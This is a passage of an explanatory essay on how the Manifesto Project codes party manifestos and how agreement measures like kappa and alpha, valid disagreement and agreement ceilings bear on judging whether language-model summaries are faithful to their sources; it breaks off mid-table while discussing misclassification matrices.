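# Political Text Coding and the Judgment of Language Model Faithfulness: What Reader Disagreement Shows

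## How documents are turned into positions, and how agreement is measured

In political text coding, trained readers assign each statement in a political document to a category from a fixed list, so that researchers can count the statements and compare what parties stand for. Political scientists have applied this method to election manifestos since the 1970s, and have also measured how often trained readers of the same text choose different categories. People now check summaries written by language models and publish figures for how often a model misrepresents its source. These figures depend on how the checkers read the source, so disagreement between trained readers about what a document means raises the question of when a model's summary can be called wrong.

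What reader disagreement shows depends partly on how readers turn a text into a recorded judgment, and partly on how researchers measure agreement between those judgments. The Manifesto Project, one of the largest efforts to code political texts, illustrates both.

### From manifesto to left-right score

The Manifesto Project began in 1979 as a group of scholars who each collected and coded the manifestos of one country. In a second phase, which started in 1989, the project hired coders (people who assign categories to text) and trained them with a codebook, the written rules for choosing a category. *Manifesto Coding Instructions* (Volkens, 2002) sets out those rules. The project's dataset now covers more than 1,000 parties in over 50 countries from 1945 onwards (Lehmann, Franzmann and colleagues, 2024, *Manifesto Project Dataset*).

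The project first looks for the programme that a party publishes for a national election, because party conventions usually ratify it and it represents the whole party rather than one faction. If a party publishes no programme, coders may have to use a newspaper summary of its pledges. They skip statistics, tables of contents, section headings and any introduction by the party leader.

The coder then splits the remaining text into quasi-sentences, each of which is a sentence, or part of one, that makes a single statement. "We will cut taxes and reduce our military forces" contains two. An opening line about foreign policy followed by six short promises contains seven. Three of those promises concern disarmament, but they count separately because each names a different measure. The same rules apply in every country, but coders need to know the language to divide its sentences, as Cova (2023)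 points out in *Back to the Basics*.

Next, the coder gives each quasi-sentence one of 56 codes. The codes fall into seven domains: external relations, freedom and democracy, the political system, the economy, welfare and quality of life, the fabric of society, and social groups. Coders read the whole paragraph before they choose a code. They must code the statement itself, not the consequences they expect from it. A statement that fits no category gets 000, though Volkens asks coders to avoid this wherever they can. A sentence that only links two others takes the code of its neighbours.

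Two categories often fit the same statement, and the codebook has tie-breaking rules for the common cases. Specific policy categories take precedence over social groups and over the catch-all category Economic Goals. For example, a promise of more social security for workers is coded under welfare, not labour groups. Farmers are an exception among the social groups, because anything aimed at them is coded under agriculture. Where no rule applies, the coder decides which concern matters most in the statement.

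*Day 3* (Benoit, 2011), a set of lecture slides on content analysis, lets students try this on a short passage from the handbook. The passage comes from a New Zealand National Party manifesto, which the handbook dates to 1972 although the text refers to 1975 as the current year. The official solution divides the passage's five sentences into seven quasi-sentences, which are paraphrased here with their codes and their place in the left-right index.

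| Statement | Code and category | Side in the index |
|---|---|---|
| Continued double-figure inflation will ruin the economy | 414 Economic Orthodoxy | Right |
| Fighting the rising cost of living is the chief economic task | 414 Economic Orthodoxy | Right |
| Unemployment wastes productive effort | 410 Productivity | Neither |
| The party supports full employment | 408 Economic Goals | Neither |
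| The party supports the dignity of labour | 701 Labour Groups: Positive | Left |
| The party refuses to use unemployment to balance the economy | 701 Labour Groups: Positive | Left |
| The party will restore a national council and consult industry, farmers and unions | 405 Corporatism | Neither |

The third, fourth and fifth statements all come from one sentence. The project normally splits sentences this finely. In another handbook exercise, from the 1983 manifesto of Britain's Liberal/SDP Alliance, a single sentence on why unemployment is a scandal yields seven quasi-sentences in six categories, including Productivity, Social Harmony and Law and Order.

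Once the coder has finished, the project divides the number of quasi-sentences in each category by the total, which gives the category's share of the manifesto. To place the party on one scale, it adds up the shares of 13 categories that it classes as right and subtracts the shares of 13 that it classes as left. If R and L are the numbers of right and left quasi-sentences and N is the total number, then:

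left-right index = 100 × (R − L) / N

Political scientists call this index RILE. It can run from −100 to 100, but *Scaling Policy Preferences from Coded Political Texts* (Lowe, Benoit and colleagues, 2011) puts its practical range at about −50 to 50. The New Zealand passage has two right statements, two left ones and three that count for neither side, so its index is 100 × (2 − 2) / 7 = 0. If a coder decided that the refusal to use unemployment was a general economic goal and gave it code 408, the index would become 100 × (2 − 1) / 7, or about 14. A full manifesto has many more quasi-sentences, so one changed code moves its score far less, but a coder who repeatedly preferred one category to the other would still move it.

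A party's score depends on the formula as well as the codes. Lowe and colleagues describe a manifesto of 200 sentences, 100 of them coded right and none left, which scores 50. If the party adds 50 sentences on subjects that belong to neither side, the score drops to 40. The party then appears to have moved towards the centre, although it has withdrawn nothing. Sentences that coders could not classify have the same effect, because they count towards the total, N.

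Other researchers have therefore divided by R + L instead of N. That removes the effect of neutral sentences, but it gives the most extreme score to any party with no left-wing sentences, whether it wrote one right-wing sentence or a hundred. Lowe and colleagues propose the logarithm of (R + 0.5) / (L + 0.5), in which an extra sentence counts for less when the party has already written a lot on the subject. They compare two parties writing about European integration. One goes from 50 sentences in favour and 20 against to 50 and 21, which a reader would hardly notice. The other goes from 10 and 4 to 10 and 5, which looks more like a change of policy. These formulas can give different scores from the same codes, so a model that describes a party as moderately right-wing could agree with one score and disagree with another without having misread any sentence.

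### Faithfulness and truth

A statement about a source is faithful if the source supports it, whether or not the statement is true of the world. When people complain that a model misrepresents a document, they mean that it is unfaithful in this sense. If a model writes that the National Party expected continued inflation to ruin New Zealand's economy, the statement is faithful to the passage even if every economist would reject the forecast. If the model's summary adds that the party won the 1975 election, the addition is true but unfaithful, because no manifesto written before the vote could support it. A summary in which the party accepts some unemployment in exchange for lower inflation would also be unfaithful, whatever the party later did in office.

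These cases are easy because anyone who reads the passage will give the same verdict. A summary that called the passage strongly pro-labour would be harder to judge. The official solution gives it some support by coding two of the seven statements as "Labour Groups: Positive". But a reader who took the statement on balancing the economy as ordinary economic policy would find only a passing phrase about the dignity of labour. Looking up facts about New Zealand would not settle this disagreement, because it is about how to read the text.

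A coder and a person who checks a model's summary therefore do similar work. Both compare a short description with a text, and their choices can be checked against another reader's. The coder chooses among 56 categories, while the checker usually has only two, faithful and unfaithful.

### Three ways to test a coder

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. Validity is the degree to which the measurement captures what researchers want it to capture. A procedure can be reliable without being valid. In an example from Benoit, a coder who filed every statement under economic growth would be perfectly reliable, but the data would be worthless. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, similarly note that two witnesses to the same event may share a prejudice and agree on a wrong account of it. Disagreement among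 coders also casts doubt on validity, because it means that either some of them are wrong or the categories do not suit the text.

Researchers test reliability in three ways, which differ in what they compare.

- **Stability:** the same coder codes the same text again after some time. Any difference comes from the coder's own inconsistency.
- **Reproducibility:** different coders work on the same text independently, from the same instructions. Differences can come from inconsistency within each coder and from disagreement between them.
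- **Accuracy:** the researcher compares a coder's work with a version that the researcher treats as correct, known as a master coding or gold standard. Differences now also include any shared departure from that standard.

Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide to the agreement measures in a text analysis program, ranks accuracy as the strongest evidence, followed by reproducibility (which he calls replicability) and then stability. He still recommends reproducibility for most work, because accuracy must be measured against a trusted standard. Such standards rarely exist, and a researcher who already had the correct codes for a whole collection would not need coders.

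He also insists that the coders work independently. If they discuss hard cases or settle them by consensus, their agreement rises, but it no longer shows that the written instructions would lead other people to the same codes. In the Manifesto Project, Volkens asks coders who are unsure to contact the supervisor, who makes and explains the decision. This makes the data more uniform, but part of that uniformity comes from the supervisor rather than the codebook.

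The project relies mainly on a test of accuracy. Before starting on a real manifesto, each new coder codes extracts from a 1966 speech by the leader of Australia's Country Party, and the supervisor checks the result. Benoit describes the reliability figure in the project's dataset as the correlation between the coder's category percentages and those of the master coding, which Volkens made herself. This measure is lenient. A coder could swap two codes in the New Zealand passage, putting the statement on wasted effort under Economic Goals and the one on full employment under Productivity. Two of the seven codes would then be wrong, but every category would keep its share, and the correlation would be perfect.

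After training, nearly every manifesto has only one coder, who codes it once, according to *Coder reliability and misclassification in the human coding of party manifestos*. For most documents, the dataset therefore has no second, independent set of codes to compare with the first.

A master coding is itself somebody's reading. Carletta (1996), in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, argues that subjective coding has no real experts, and that comparing beginners with an expert mainly shows how well the instructions convey what the expert thinks they convey. To call a model wrong because it disagrees with the master coding, researchers therefore need a further reason to think that coding is the only defensible reading. Some disagreement is valid disagreement, which recurs because the text supports more than one reading.

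### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Suppose two coders have worked independently on the same items. The simplest measure of their agreement is the number of items on which they chose the same category, divided by the total number of items:

percent agreement = 100 × (items with the same code) / (all items)

Benoit works through an example from Krippendorff in which two coders mark each of ten articles 1 if it has a certain feature and 0 if it does not.

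| Article | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coder B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The coders agree on six articles, so percent agreement is 60%. Most of that agreement consists of shared zeros, and two coders who both write 0 most of the time will often agree even if neither reads the articles. Chance agreement also falls as the number of categories grows. Two people choosing at random agree half the time when there are two equally common categories and a quarter of the time when there are four.

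Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, Ao, with the agreement expected by chance, Ae:

kappa = (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae)

The numerator is how much the coders agreed beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have agreed beyond chance. For kappa, Ae is calculated from how often each coder used each code. Coder A wrote 1 for 20% of the articles and coder B for 40%. If their choices were unrelated, both would write 1 for 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of articles and both would write 0 for 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%. Expected agreement is therefore 56%, and kappa is (0.60 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.091.

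Krippendorff's alpha works with disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − Do / De

Here Do is the observed disagreement and De the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha pools all 20 codes, 6 ones and 14 zeros, instead of treating each coder's habits separately. De is the probability that two codes drawn from this pool differ, which is (2 × 6 × 14) / (20 × 19), or about 0.442. The coders disagreed on four of the ten articles, so Do is 0.4 and alpha is 1 − 0.4/0.442, or about 0.095.

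Kappa and alpha both equal 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance, and they fall below 0 when it is worse than chance. These two coders agreed 60% of the time, which is barely better than chance. Kappa in its original form compares two coders and treats all disagreements alike. Alpha can compare any number of coders and also works with ordered or numerical scales, where a difference between 1 and 5 can count for more than a difference between 1 and 2.

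Krippendorff's usual benchmarks for agreement, which are not mathematically derived, are 0.8 for good reliability and 0.667 as the lowest level that permits tentative conclusions. Carletta, who introduced them to computational linguists, repeats his caveat that the acceptable level depends entirely on how the data will be used. A researcher who needs only a broad trend across hundreds of manifestos can tolerate random coding errors that would make a verdict on one sentence worthless.

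The value also depends on how chance agreement is defined, which has nothing to do with the coders' skill. Artstein and Poesio give an example in which two coders sort 100 utterances into two categories and agree on 70. Kappa is 0.348. The corresponding coefficient is 0.40 if chance means picking each category equally often, and 0.341 if it means that both coders draw from one shared distribution. The differences are small here, but other researchers have found data that pass the 0.67 threshold on one coefficient and fail it on another.

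Grimmer, King and Superti (2015), in *The Unreliability of Measures of Intercoder Reliability*, object to how researchers use the thresholds. A team typically revises its coding rules until the coefficient passes an arbitrary level, settles the remaining disagreements just as arbitrarily, and ignores them in the analysis. Grimmer and colleagues show that this can severely bias the results. Disagreements that fall mostly on one kind of text or in one direction do not cancel out, even when there are few of them.

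### When errors are rare

A good model-written summary contains few unfaithful sentences, and agreement figures give odd results when judges are looking for something uncommon. Suppose two judges, who may be people or models, compare each sentence of a 100-sentence summary with the source and flag the ones they find unfaithful. Each judge flags six sentences, and three of these are the same.

| | Judge B flags | Judge B does not flag | Total |
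|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A flags | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Judge A does not flag | 3 | 91 | 94 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

The judges agree on 3 + 91 = 94 sentences, so a report could truthfully give their agreement as 94%. By chance alone, they would agree on 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.7% of the sentences. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), about 0.47, and alpha is almost the same. Both are well below Krippendorff's lower benchmark. The judges flagged nine different sentences in total, and only three of those were flagged by both.

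A third judge who never flagged anything would also agree with judge A on 94% of the sentences, but the kappa between them would be 0. Percent agreement therefore cannot distinguish a judge who finds half of the sentences that judge A flags from one who finds none. When errors are rarer, kappa can even be negative despite high percent agreement. Artstein and Poesio point out that when 95% of the items belong to one category, two coders choosing at random in those proportions agree 90.5% of the time, so an observed agreement of 90% is worse than chance.

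Kappa is more informative here, but it is unstable with so few flags. If the judges had shared four flags instead of three, percent agreement would have risen by two points, to 96%, and kappa would have risen from 0.47 to 0.65. With two shared flags, kappa would have been 0.29, and it would have passed 0.8 only if they had shared at least five of their six. One or two verdicts can therefore determine whether a test on 100 sentences gives a respectable or a poor kappa, and a dependable figure requires checking enough sentences to find a fair number of errors.

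The number of unflagged sentences also affects both measures. If the same flags came from a summary of only 20 sentences, percent agreement would be 70% and kappa 0.29. In a text of 1,000 sentences, agreement would be 99.4% and kappa 0.50. Carletta warns of this dependence on the choice of units and discusses a measure that avoids it. Among the items that at least one coder marked, it gives the share that both marked. In the example that share is 3 out of 9, or 33%, whatever the length of the text. The measure does not correct for chance or show which judge missed what.

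The choice of rule can also change the reported rate of unfaithful sentences. Each judge alone flags 6% of the sentences, but the two agree on only half of the sentences each one flags, so their matching rates don't confirm each other. If a sentence counts as unfaithful only when both judges flag it, the rate is 3%. If one flag is enough, it is 9%, even though the model's output is the same. A reader who sees only the published rate and "94% agreement" cannot tell which rule the checkers used.

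## Why competent readers disagree about the same text

When two judges flag different sentences of the same summary, one of them may have made a mistake, or the source may support both readings. Specialists in content analysis, the systematic coding of texts, have mostly treated disagreement as a sign of mistakes. Some now argue that some disagreement reflects something true about the text.

### Disagreement as error

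Krippendorff defends the orthodox view on practical grounds. Researchers analyse the codes rather than the texts, so they need to know what each code stands for. If coding is fully reproducible, an analyst can use the instructions to work back from a code to what the text contained. The analyst cannot do this when independent coders give the same statement different codes. Krippendorff attributes such disagreement to coders who lack skill or hold unusual prejudices, or to instructions that are unclear or do not suit the material. If a coder assigns two codes where the instructions allow one, Krippendorff considers this a confusion that the research team should correct.

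Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, hold that researchers can trust conclusions from coded data only after showing that the data are reliable. They care about how far the data fall short of perfect agreement and whether the analysis can tolerate the shortfall. They consider it irrelevant whether coders agree more often than chance would predict.

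Krippendorff holds that agreement among coders is necessary for validity but does not guarantee it. *Whose truth is it anyway* attributes to researchers who code texts the stronger assumption that consensus among coders guarantees a valid reading.

### Disagreement as a property of the text

In *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement*, Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues (2023) reject the assumption that every statement has exactly one correct code. They use the term "valid disagreement" for the recurring splits between coders that result when more than one code is correct. They describe three forms of it, with examples from their own projects.

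A text is ambiguous when it contains too little information to settle the code. Writers leave out what their readers don't need, and some are vague on purpose. While coding election forecasts, the team found a tweet by the US data journalist Nate Silver about the 2016 presidential race. Silver complained that some Democrats, wrongly in his view, thought it savvy to expect a Trump victory and naive to think he could lose. The codebook had a category for who the writer expected to win. Silver may have been predicting Trump's defeat, or he may only have meant that it was possible. He was writing about Democrats' attitudes, so he didn't need to specify.

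Polysemy arises when a writer conveys several meanings at once. Silver, by contrast, presumably had one forecast in mind, even if coders cannot tell which. In a TikTok video that the team studied, Palestinian protesters raise a sign that reads "We cannot breathe since 1948". Any coder would record criticism of Israel, but coders could reasonably differ over what else the protesters mean. The wording echoes the last words of George Floyd, whom police in Minnesota murdered in 2020, so they may also be criticising the United States. The sign also names 1948, the year of Israel's independence, rather than 1967, the year more closely associated with the occupation of the Palestinian territories, so they may be denying Israel's right to exist.

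Interchangeability arises when the meaning is clear but the codebook offers several ways to record it. In 2020 the US politician Stacey Abrams tweeted that Donald Trump knew he would "likely not win" if participation was full. Coders had to record the candidate, the outcome (win or defeat) and the probability. A coder who understood Abrams correctly could record a likely defeat, by attaching "not" to "win", or an unlikely win, by attaching it to "likely". Senator Bernie Sanders said he did not believe Democrats would defeat Trump with a candidate like Joe Biden, which could plausibly be coded as an unlikely Biden win, an unlikely Trump defeat, a likely Trump win or a likely Biden defeat.

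A single sentence can combine all three forms. The economist Paul Krugman wrote that it would be "almost impossible for Trump to win reelection legitimately", and Baden and colleagues count at least five valid codings. Krugman may have been thinking of objectionable but legal tactics, which would make a Trump win remotely possible, or of fraud, which would make a real win very unlikely. Coders can also record either prediction as a statement about defeat, which makes four codings. The fifth is an illegitimate win, which the word "legitimately" suggests is possible, though Krugman gave no probability for it.

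### Narrower instructions and their cost

The standard view is that such cases call for better instructions. Baden and colleagues accept that researchers can force agreement in most cases, but they argue that doing so can make the data less valid. They wrote some of these instructions themselves. If a negation could belong to the outcome or to the probability, coders had to attach it to the probability. If a forecast implied both one candidate's win and the other's defeat, coders had to code only the win. Under these rules, every coder should record Abrams's tweet as an unlikely Trump win and Sanders's remark as an unlikely Biden win.

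Rules for coding forecasts can create differences in the data that come only from phrasing. If Abrams had written that Trump would probably lose, coders would have recorded a likely defeat instead, although the prediction is the same. An analyst could fix this problem by merging the two codings afterward. But every new rule can also conflict with an older one, and coders make more mistakes when they have more rules to remember.

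Ambiguity is harder to remove with coding rules. In another project, on references to conspiracy theories, the team found a comment from early in the Covid-19 pandemic on the Israeli news site Walla!. A user asked whether it wasn't strange that doctors and nurses had not yet caught the virus and died. One solution is to count only explicit references, but these made up a tiny fraction of the posts, and people who fear disapproval have good reason to hint. Another is to tell coders to read either as a suspicious person who sees conspiracies wherever possible or as a mainstream reader who notices only blunt references. Coders given the same instruction might agree almost perfectly, yet the two groups would give the Walla! comment opposite codes. Agreement within each group would show that the coders had followed their instructions, but not which reading the comment supports.

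For polysemy, researchers can let coders record every code that applies. Krippendorff and Craggs, whom Baden and colleagues quote, accepted that several values often describe a unit more naturally than one. But a list of codes leaves out any meaning that comes from their combination. A coder who ticks "Israel" and "United States" for the protesters' sign has not recorded that the protesters compare the two.

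Benoit (2012) likewise presents reliability and validity as a trade-off in *Day 4*, a set of lecture slides on text analysis. How much a rule reduces validity depends on the research question. Researchers studying how mainstream readers understand the news can reasonably tell coders to read as those readers would. Baden and colleagues allow such rules, provided that researchers disclose and justify them and discuss how they affect the results.

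Their own remedy is to measure valid disagreement instead of suppressing it. Several coders should read each text where possible, and many coders should read a smaller sample. The coders are biased if their identity predicts the differences. If the same texts divide coders regardless of who they are, the disagreement is valid, and researchers should discount it when they calculate reliability.

A weakness of this test is that a text can also divide coders repeatedly because it is hard to read. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, point out that long or technical texts lead to more mistakes. If half of all coders misread a double negative, new coders will split over it too, even though one reading is wrong. A project that discounted all such disagreement would get a better reliability score just by choosing difficult texts.

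To tell the two apart, someone has to examine the coders' reasons. Baden and colleagues recommend this, and Weber-Genzel and colleagues turned it into a procedure in *VariErr NLI* (2024). Four people judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, for 500 pairs of sentences. They could choose more than one answer but had to explain each in a sentence, and they gave 1,933 answers in total. In a second round, the same four people judged which explanations were valid. Two different answers with valid explanations point to valid disagreement, while an answer whose explanation is judged invalid is probably a mistake. The procedure would also work for checking a summary against its source, which is a similar task, but it takes much more labour than collecting verdicts alone.

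### Five sources of disagreement

Open meaning is only one reason coders differ. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation, the computer science term for coding. They conclude that problems that look alike in the data often need different solutions. In political text coding, it helps to distinguish five sources of disagreement. In the table below, the examples of slips and coder leanings come from Chew and colleagues, and the examples of unclear rules and missing context come from *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026).

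| Source | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Slips | A coder correctly marks a claim about Venus as true, then marks it false on another occasion because of tiredness | Checking the codes and correcting them |
| Unclear rules | In "Berlin decided", one coder marks Berlin as a place and another marks it as an organisation, since it stands for a government | A rule for city names that stand for governments |
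| Coder leanings | One coder always marks a medical claim as true and another always marks it as false, because only one has the expertise | Training, or a different choice of coders |
| Missing context | A post contains a slur that the targeted group has reclaimed, and coders cannot see who wrote it | Information about the author |
| Open meaning | The protesters may or may not be criticising the United States as well as Israel | Nothing, unless the researcher changes the question or accepts both answers |

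Treating low agreement as carelessness can harm annotators. Harvey and colleagues describe research on managers who did this, rejecting the work of large numbers of annotators and not paying them. Widespread disagreement more likely means that the instructions are unclear or that the material lacks the necessary information, and new annotators would have had the same trouble.

Asking coders to repeat their work helps to identify slips. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of work on annotator disagreement, cites research by Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Harvey and colleagues report that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main computational linguistics archive included such a check. Inconsistency does not prove carelessness, because a coder who sees two good readings may choose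 a different one each time. But if two coders disagree and each gives their own answer again when repeating the work, slips are an unlikely explanation.

Disagreements caused by coders' political leanings are hard to separate from those caused by ambiguous text. If a coder lacks medical knowledge, training can supply it, and both coders will then accept that one of them was wrong. But a coder's political outlook may determine which of two defensible readings comes to mind. Replacing that coder would end the disagreement without showing that either reading was a mistake.

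*Different Tastes of Entities* (2024) is one of the few papers that count the sources of disagreement. It sorts samples of conflicting labels in three languages by cause. The labels come from a simple task, marking names in a text as people, places, organisations and so on.

| Cause of the conflict | English | Danish | Bavarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text ambiguity | 9.5% | 6.0% | 15.6% |
| Annotator error | 10.5% | 41.5% | 67.2% |
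| Changes in the guidelines (the remainder) | 80% | 52.5% | 17.2% |

Most of these conflicts came from rules and mistakes, as the orthodox view predicts. The share due to ambiguity is probably higher in political coding, where coders have to interpret whole statements. The count also depends on the assessors' judgment. They found it hardest to decide whether an annotator lacked background knowledge (classed as an error) or the text lacked context (ambiguity).

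### What "irreducible" means

Irreducible disagreement is the disagreement that remains after people have corrected mistakes and clarified the rules. It depends on the text, the codebook and the group of readers, so changing any of these can remove or create it.

How coders interpret a comment can depend on how much of the conversation they see. Another Walla! user replied to the comment about doctors and nurses by saying that those in China had died. The first user then asserted that everyone who works with clients had been immunised. A coder who reads the whole exchange has more reason to see a conspiracy theory in it than one who reads only the first comment, although Baden and colleagues think even the full exchange can be read another way.

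The codebook determines which differences coders have to record. If they had to record only whether the writer expected Trump to win, nobody would disagree about Abrams's tweet. *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021), a study of instructions for online workers, defines ambiguity as an interaction between an item and the guidelines. Xu and Jurgens likewise note that a text can be clear under one formulation of a task and ambiguous under another. Coders would also agree on a code for the New Zealand manifesto's statement about refusing to use unemployment to balance the economy if a rule ranked Labour Groups above Economic Goals, but readers could still differ about which concern mattered more to the party.

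Readers bring different knowledge and expectations to a text. Baden and colleagues note that how people read Krugman's sentence depends on their ideology, since left-leaning US media presented Trump as quite capable of fraud. Coders who all shared that background might unanimously assume that Krugman was referring to illegal means, while adding coders with other views would produce disagreement. Unanimity among a few similar coders is therefore weak evidence that a text has only one reading.

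Researchers often settle disagreements by adjudication, in which the coders discuss the case or another reader decides. This produces a single label but does not make the disagreement reducible. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* that an independent adjudicator's label is one more expert opinion, because a different adjudicator might have chosen a different label. If 70% of qualified readers prefer one reading and 30% prefer another, an adjudicator drawn from the same group will choose the second reading three times in ten.

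### The agreement ceiling

Irreducible disagreement among readers limits how well any person or model can score on a test of agreement with them. The limit depends on p_i(c), the probability that a randomly chosen reader gives item i the label c. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) defines these probabilities for a particular group of readers, set of guidelines, context and list of labels, so the limit holds only for that combination.

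Suppose two readers label item i independently. The probability that both choose label c is p_i(c) × p_i(c). They can agree on any of the labels, so their total probability of agreement is the sum of these squares. Averaging over all items gives:

agreement between two readers = mean over items of [ sum over labels of p_i(c)² ]

Now suppose that a model gives one fixed answer per item. If it answers c, it agrees with a randomly chosen reader with probability p_i(c). It does best by always choosing the most common label, which gives the agreement ceiling:

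agreement ceiling = mean over items of [ largest p_i(c) ]

For example, a test might have 80% clear items, which every reader labels the same way, and 20% that divide readers 70 to 30.

| Items | Share of the test | Two readers agree | Best single answer agrees with a reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Split 70/30 | 20% | 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% | 70% |
| All | 100% | 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 91.6% | 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 94% |

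A model that always gives the most common reading agrees with people 94% of the time, while they agree with each other only 91.6% of the time, because people sometimes hold the less common reading. On a split item, a reader in the minority agrees with only 30% of the others, whereas the model is never in the minority. On any set of items, such a model agrees with people at least as often as they agree with each other. This is because the p_i(c) for each item sum to 1, so the sum of their squares can never exceed the largest p_i(c). The two are equal only when readers are unanimous or divide evenly among the labels they use.

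A model can agree with people more than people agree with each other, although many researchers have assumed otherwise. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested this assumption by simulation. Two simulated annotators labelled items with the same probabilities, so they differed only by chance. A model trained on 1,000 of their labels reached an average kappa of about 0.35 with them on new items, while their kappa with each other was 0.16. The model's agreement was higher because it had learned which label was more likely and always gave it. It kept this advantage in many further simulations in which the annotators had different thresholds or behaved more consistently, but lost it when they relied heavily on information that the model did not have. Richie and colleagues also cite a 2017 study by Boguslav and Cohen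 that found 20 real systems with higher agreement than the annotators.

A model that scores 94% in the example has given the most popular reading every time, yet the test still counts 6% of its comparisons with readers as errors. The score does not mean that the model reads better than people do. If another model scores 90%, six of its ten points of disagreement are unavoidable and only four could come from worse answers. A model that gave the less common reading of every split item would score 86%, even if each of those readings were defensible.

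Elangovan and colleagues checked this reasoning against the work of radiologists. Five radiologists labelled 500 chest X-rays for various conditions, and the majority label was treated as correct. Three other radiologists then labelled the same images. If experts all follow the same probabilities, a new radiologist should match the majority label about as often as the original five chose it. Where the five had been almost or completely unanimous, the new radiologists were right 95% of the time. Where the five had split three to two, the predicted score was 60% and the new radiologists scored 63%. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so it is hard to tell an expert from someone guessing on the divided cases.

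Estimating the ceiling for a real test is harder, because researchers seldom have enough readers per item to know the probabilities. Suppose that three people read each item in the example. On an item that divides readers 70 to 30, all three will give the same label 37% of the time, since 0.7³ + 0.3³ = 0.37, and the item will look clear. Otherwise, two of the three will agree. The observed share of readers who choose the most common label therefore averages 0.37 × 1 + 0.63 × 2/3 = 79% instead of 70%, and the estimated ceiling is 95.8% instead of 94%.

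Slips have the opposite effect. If readers choose between two labels and record the wrong one 5% of the time, the best single answer matches 95% of the recorded labels on clear items and 68% on split items. The overall ceiling then falls to 89.6%, and a researcher who treated all the disagreement as valid would excuse errors the model could have avoided.

These problems are serious in practice. Inoshita estimated the ceiling for GoEmotions, a collection of online comments, each labelled for emotion by an average of 3.41 people. With seven emotion categories, the estimates ranged from about 61% to 74%, depending on the statistical method. Some implied that a standard classifier had already reached the ceiling, and others that it was still far below it. The only conclusion that passed all of Inoshita's checks was that at least about a third of the classifier's errors were irreducible.

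## Experiments in which trained coders re-code the same manifestos

Researchers can estimate an agreement ceiling only if many people have read the same statements. The Manifesto Project seldom produces such data because nearly all its documents have a single coder. In *Coder reliability and misclassification in the human coding of party manifestos*, Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2012) had a group of trained coders code the same statements from two short texts and compared the results with the project's master coding.

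### The 2012 experiment

The participants were coders whom the project had trained and used to code real manifestos. In an online test, they coded a British and a New Zealand excerpt that serve as worked examples in the project's handbook. The New Zealand excerpt includes the National Party's passage on inflation and unemployment. Both excerpts were already divided into quasi-sentences, so the coders only had to choose a code for each one.

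The 2012 experiment excluded all disagreement about how to divide the text into quasi-sentences, which made the task easier than ordinary coding. In the project's reliability tests, the number of quasi-sentences that coders found in the same text had a standard deviation of 19, according to Benoit.

| | British excerpt | New Zealand excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | 107 | 72 |
| Coders | 17 | 12 |
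| Median kappa with the master coding | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Average share of codes that match the master coding | 47.4% | 60.0% |

The percentages come from *Right Domain, Wrong Code* (Li and Fang, 2026), which tests language models on manifesto coding. Li and Fang recalculated agreement from the coders' released labels, leaving out the same coders as the original analysis. On average, a coder disagreed with the master coding on about 56 of the 107 British statements and 29 of the 72 from New Zealand. Both median kappas are below Krippendorff's lower benchmark of 0.667.

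The correction for chance explains little of this. With 56 categories, two people rarely pick the same one by luck, and the figures in the table imply chance agreement of only about 8% for the British excerpt and 13% for the other. Low coefficients can also result from rare labels, as in the earlier example of the two judges. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), three untrained people labelled texts from published studies. In four of the studies, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, and alpha was below 0.45 even though the coders gave the same label more than 85% of the time. The manifesto coders had similarly low kappas because they often chose different codes from the master.

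The handbook prints the official codes for its examples, so some participants may have remembered them, which would have raised their scores. Taking the test online may also have lowered scores, because a coder who is unsure about a real manifesto can ask the supervisor, and participants presumably could not.

Agreement with the master coding also does not show how much the coders agreed with each other. The master coding puts the National Party's refusal to use unemployment as a balancing factor under Labour Groups. If all 12 coders had put it under Economic Goals, the test would have counted 12 errors even though the coders were unanimous. Grimmer and colleagues prove that when there are more than two categories, two coders can have any level of agreement and still both be wrong every time, because they may make the same mistakes.

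### How wrong codes change a party's score

A wrong code affects the left-right index only if it moves a statement from one side to another. Li and Fang mention three distinctions the codebook requires coders to make between neighbouring categories. Mistaking one category for its neighbour would have quite different effects on the index depending on which distinction was involved.

| Categories | Sides in the index | Change in the score of a 100-statement manifesto if a coder swaps one for the other |
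|---|---|---|
| Economic growth (410, formerly Productivity) and Economic Goals (408) | Neither, neither | 0 |
| Equality (503) and welfare state expansion (504) | Neither, left | 1 point |
| Incentives for firms (402) and market regulation (403) | Right, left | 2 points |

Mikhaylov and colleagues estimated a misclassification matrix to describe such errors. For each correct category, as defined by the master coding, the matrix gives the probability that a coder will record each possible category. Multiplying the matrix by the true category shares gives the shares that a coder will record on average.

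An invented matrix with three categories shows how this affects the index. In this example, the coder makes mistakes equally often in both directions.

| Master coding | Coder records right | Coder records left | Coder records neither |
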